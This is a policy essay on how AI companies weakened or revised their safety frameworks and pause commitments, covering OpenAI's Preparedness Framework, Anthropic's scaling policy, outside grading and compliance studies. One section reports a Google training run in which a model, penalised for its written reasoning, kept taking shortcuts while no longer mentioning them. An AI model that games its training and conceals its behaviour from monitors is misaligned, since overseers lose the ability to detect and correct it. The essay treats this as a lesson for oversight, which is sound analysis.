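Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have dangerous abilities. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments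 on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky identifies a real weakness in the old policy, because a threshold protects nobody if the company avoids admitting that a model has crossed it. But this is at least as good a reason to have outsiders do the measuring as to drop the pause. Kaplan's argument would apply even if the measurements were perfect. Its strongest version is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would build the most capable models. The strength of that argument depends on how much more careful Anthropic is, which is harder to show now that it has given up what Gallagher calls the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made.

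### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored each model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. It could therefore still develop and release powerful models if it added enough safeguards to lower their scores.

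In February 2025, OpenAI repeated both limits in an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, it replaced them in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Score with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High-level model | A judgment replaces a score |
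| Further development | Score with safeguards must be high or lower | Halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stricter until it does |
| Checking safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard separately | Stronger |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software | Model can do so in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
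| Critical level in AI research | Model can do AI research entirely alone | Model is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast for several months | Looser |
| Persuasion | One of the four main risks | Left to product rules and investigations of misuse | Weaker |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent auditors | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Weaker |
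| Safety drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritized" | Weaker |

OpenAI said it made the update because its models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards, its more frequent releases required faster tests, and it had learned from experience. It called its earlier way of checking safeguards "flawed". It also dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they had played no part in its practical work. The old limit for release was medium, which ruled out releasing models rated high, so the release rule changed less than its wording. The main difference is that OpenAI's leaders now decide, on the advice of an internal group, whether the safeguards are good enough, and no longer have to bring a score down to a fixed level.

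The stricter definition for cybersecurity later made a difference. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company named Astra as its first model at the Critical level, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, a model had to be able to do this in all software. (In both versions, a model can also qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.)

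Other changes removed protection without an equivalent replacement. OpenAI had wanted drills so that staff could practise for fast-moving emergencies and for "the pressures of our business or our culture". It said it would instead rely on continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming doesn't show what staff do when a safeguard fails, as a drill would. Before the July 2026 incident, staff saw warnings and let the testing continue. Staff can rehearse that kind of decision in a drill, though a drill might not have changed what they did.

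OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the new criteria, which cover only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. A manipulated election might be a disaster without meeting these criteria. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe.

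The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards, so the clause depends mostly on how honestly OpenAI assesses the overall risk.

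OpenAI loosened its procedure for changing the framework. In 2023, anyone who proposed a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. This resembled Chesterton's rule but required evidence as well as a reason. The 2025 text requires only that the internal advisory group review proposed changes and make a recommendation. OpenAI published a list of its changes and some reasons for them, but little evidence against them.

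### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards, as its framework required. OpenAI thus kept its commitment, at least in part, even though this slowed its own work.

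The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI let some of Astra's training and testing continue under new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. This complied with the rule only if those requirements, which OpenAI drew up within weeks, count as the safeguards it had not specified in 2025. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached it.

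The older versions of OpenAI's framework dealt mostly with what the company must do before releasing a model, but they also limited the development of the most dangerous ones. In August OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training and release together. It began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and monitoring every use of Astra with tools. It also said it was training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

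These changes made OpenAI's practice stricter, but its written rules lagged behind. In late September, when it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has quietly dropped a new practice that it hasn't written down.

There is also some doubt about who maintains the framework. In 2023 OpenAI assigned its preparedness team to run tests, report monthly and keep the risk levels up to date. The *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI began rewriting the framework just after disbanding the team that knew most about it.

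### Grades for safety and for keeping promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers threats to humanity's survival.

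The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". Seven months earlier, METR had listed all four among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

The grades are less informative than this charge, since anyone can compare the documents to check whether a company has removed a promise to pause. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, so a secretive company could get a worse grade than a reckless one that publishes a lot. Several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The grades also came too early to reflect OpenAI's changes in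 August.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, which is a different question from whether the companies had rewritten those promises. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised. They counted evidence up to the end of 2024.

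OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores show how little the public could verify. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, many of which were too vague to check. A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights and kept its security arrangements secret for good reason. Some of the 16 companies also hardly develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

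Precise rules are easier to check, but companies still interpret them to suit themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed safeguards against misalignment only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside critics found no ambiguity. Their reading is better, because the 2025 text mentions autonomy in describing the risk but does not make it a condition of the requirement beside that description. OpenAI had written the rule, but its interpretation did not settle what the rule meant, because it also wanted to release the model.

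xAI's case is simpler. The company promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to models made for coding.

### A norm that has lasted

One of the AI field's own norms is that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because the model might stop mentioning bad behaviour without giving it up. Google follows this norm and explains why in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), using the example of a training run in which it broke the norm by accident.

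In that run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the training was a success. Similarly, the heart drugs in CAST improved the sign that doctors watched, but more patients died.

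This was one accident at one company, but it matters to others that read their models' reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's new monitoring system examines whatever reasoning is available, and the company's 2025 framework includes readable, trustworthy reasoning among its possible safeguards. A lab that trained its models to hide their shortcuts would weaken its own monitoring.

The norm has also been much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because Google gives up one way of training its models but can still build them. Staff do not have to take the norm on trust, because the company can measure the effects of a breach within a single training run.

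If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's old policy had a flaw similar to that of Google's accidental penalty on reasoning. The policy attached serious consequences to an unwelcome finding, which gave people a reason not to report one. Google avoids this problem by not penalising the reasoning. For capability thresholds, the nearest equivalent would be to have the tests run by people who lose nothing if a model crosses one.

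### Better understanding or competitive pressure?

Companies usually present revisions as the result of learning, while critics blame competition. Learning would lead companies to revise their rules after new evidence, tighten some and loosen others, and justify the changes with arguments about danger. Competition would lead them to revise a rule when it is about to become burdensome, loosen mainly the most burdensome rules, and justify the changes by pointing to their rivals.

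Anthropic's revision is more consistent with competitive pressure. The company dropped its most burdensome commitment, and neither Karnofsky nor Kaplan justified this with evidence that its models had become less dangerous. Kaplan openly pointed to competitors. Karnofsky had learned about the rule's effect on the company's judgment, not about the risk. The revision also matches a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns.

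OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to classify because it made some rules stricter and others weaker, and OpenAI cited both danger and rivals as reasons. By then, OpenAI had judged some of its models to be "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, according to a passage quoted by METR, so the release limit was about to matter. A company in that position has reason both to plan better safeguards and to want looser rules. The Decoder notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, although its head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

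OpenAI's changes of August 2026 look much more like the result of learning. They followed a serious incident and new test results, made the company's practice stricter, and delayed its research at great cost. Competition alone would not have produced them. But the incident was public and embarrassing, so OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation.

According to the index's reviewers, four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause by July 2026. Competition is a simpler explanation than all four learning independently that such promises were a mistake, or copying the idea from each other. A promise to pause is the commitment that puts a company at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals don't make it too. OpenAI now argues that slowing frontier development requires government intervention and collective action among labs.

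Current laws do little to stop companies from weakening their promises. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers decide most of what it contains, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it. This left the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a few months later the company could drop its promise to pause without violating the compliance document.

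Gallagher would prefer a system like the one for financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit overseen by a government regulator writes the standards that companies must meet. The policy analyst Dean Ball objects that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against putting technical details into a statute, but it applies less to an expert body that can revise its standards as the technology changes and does not profit from loosening them.
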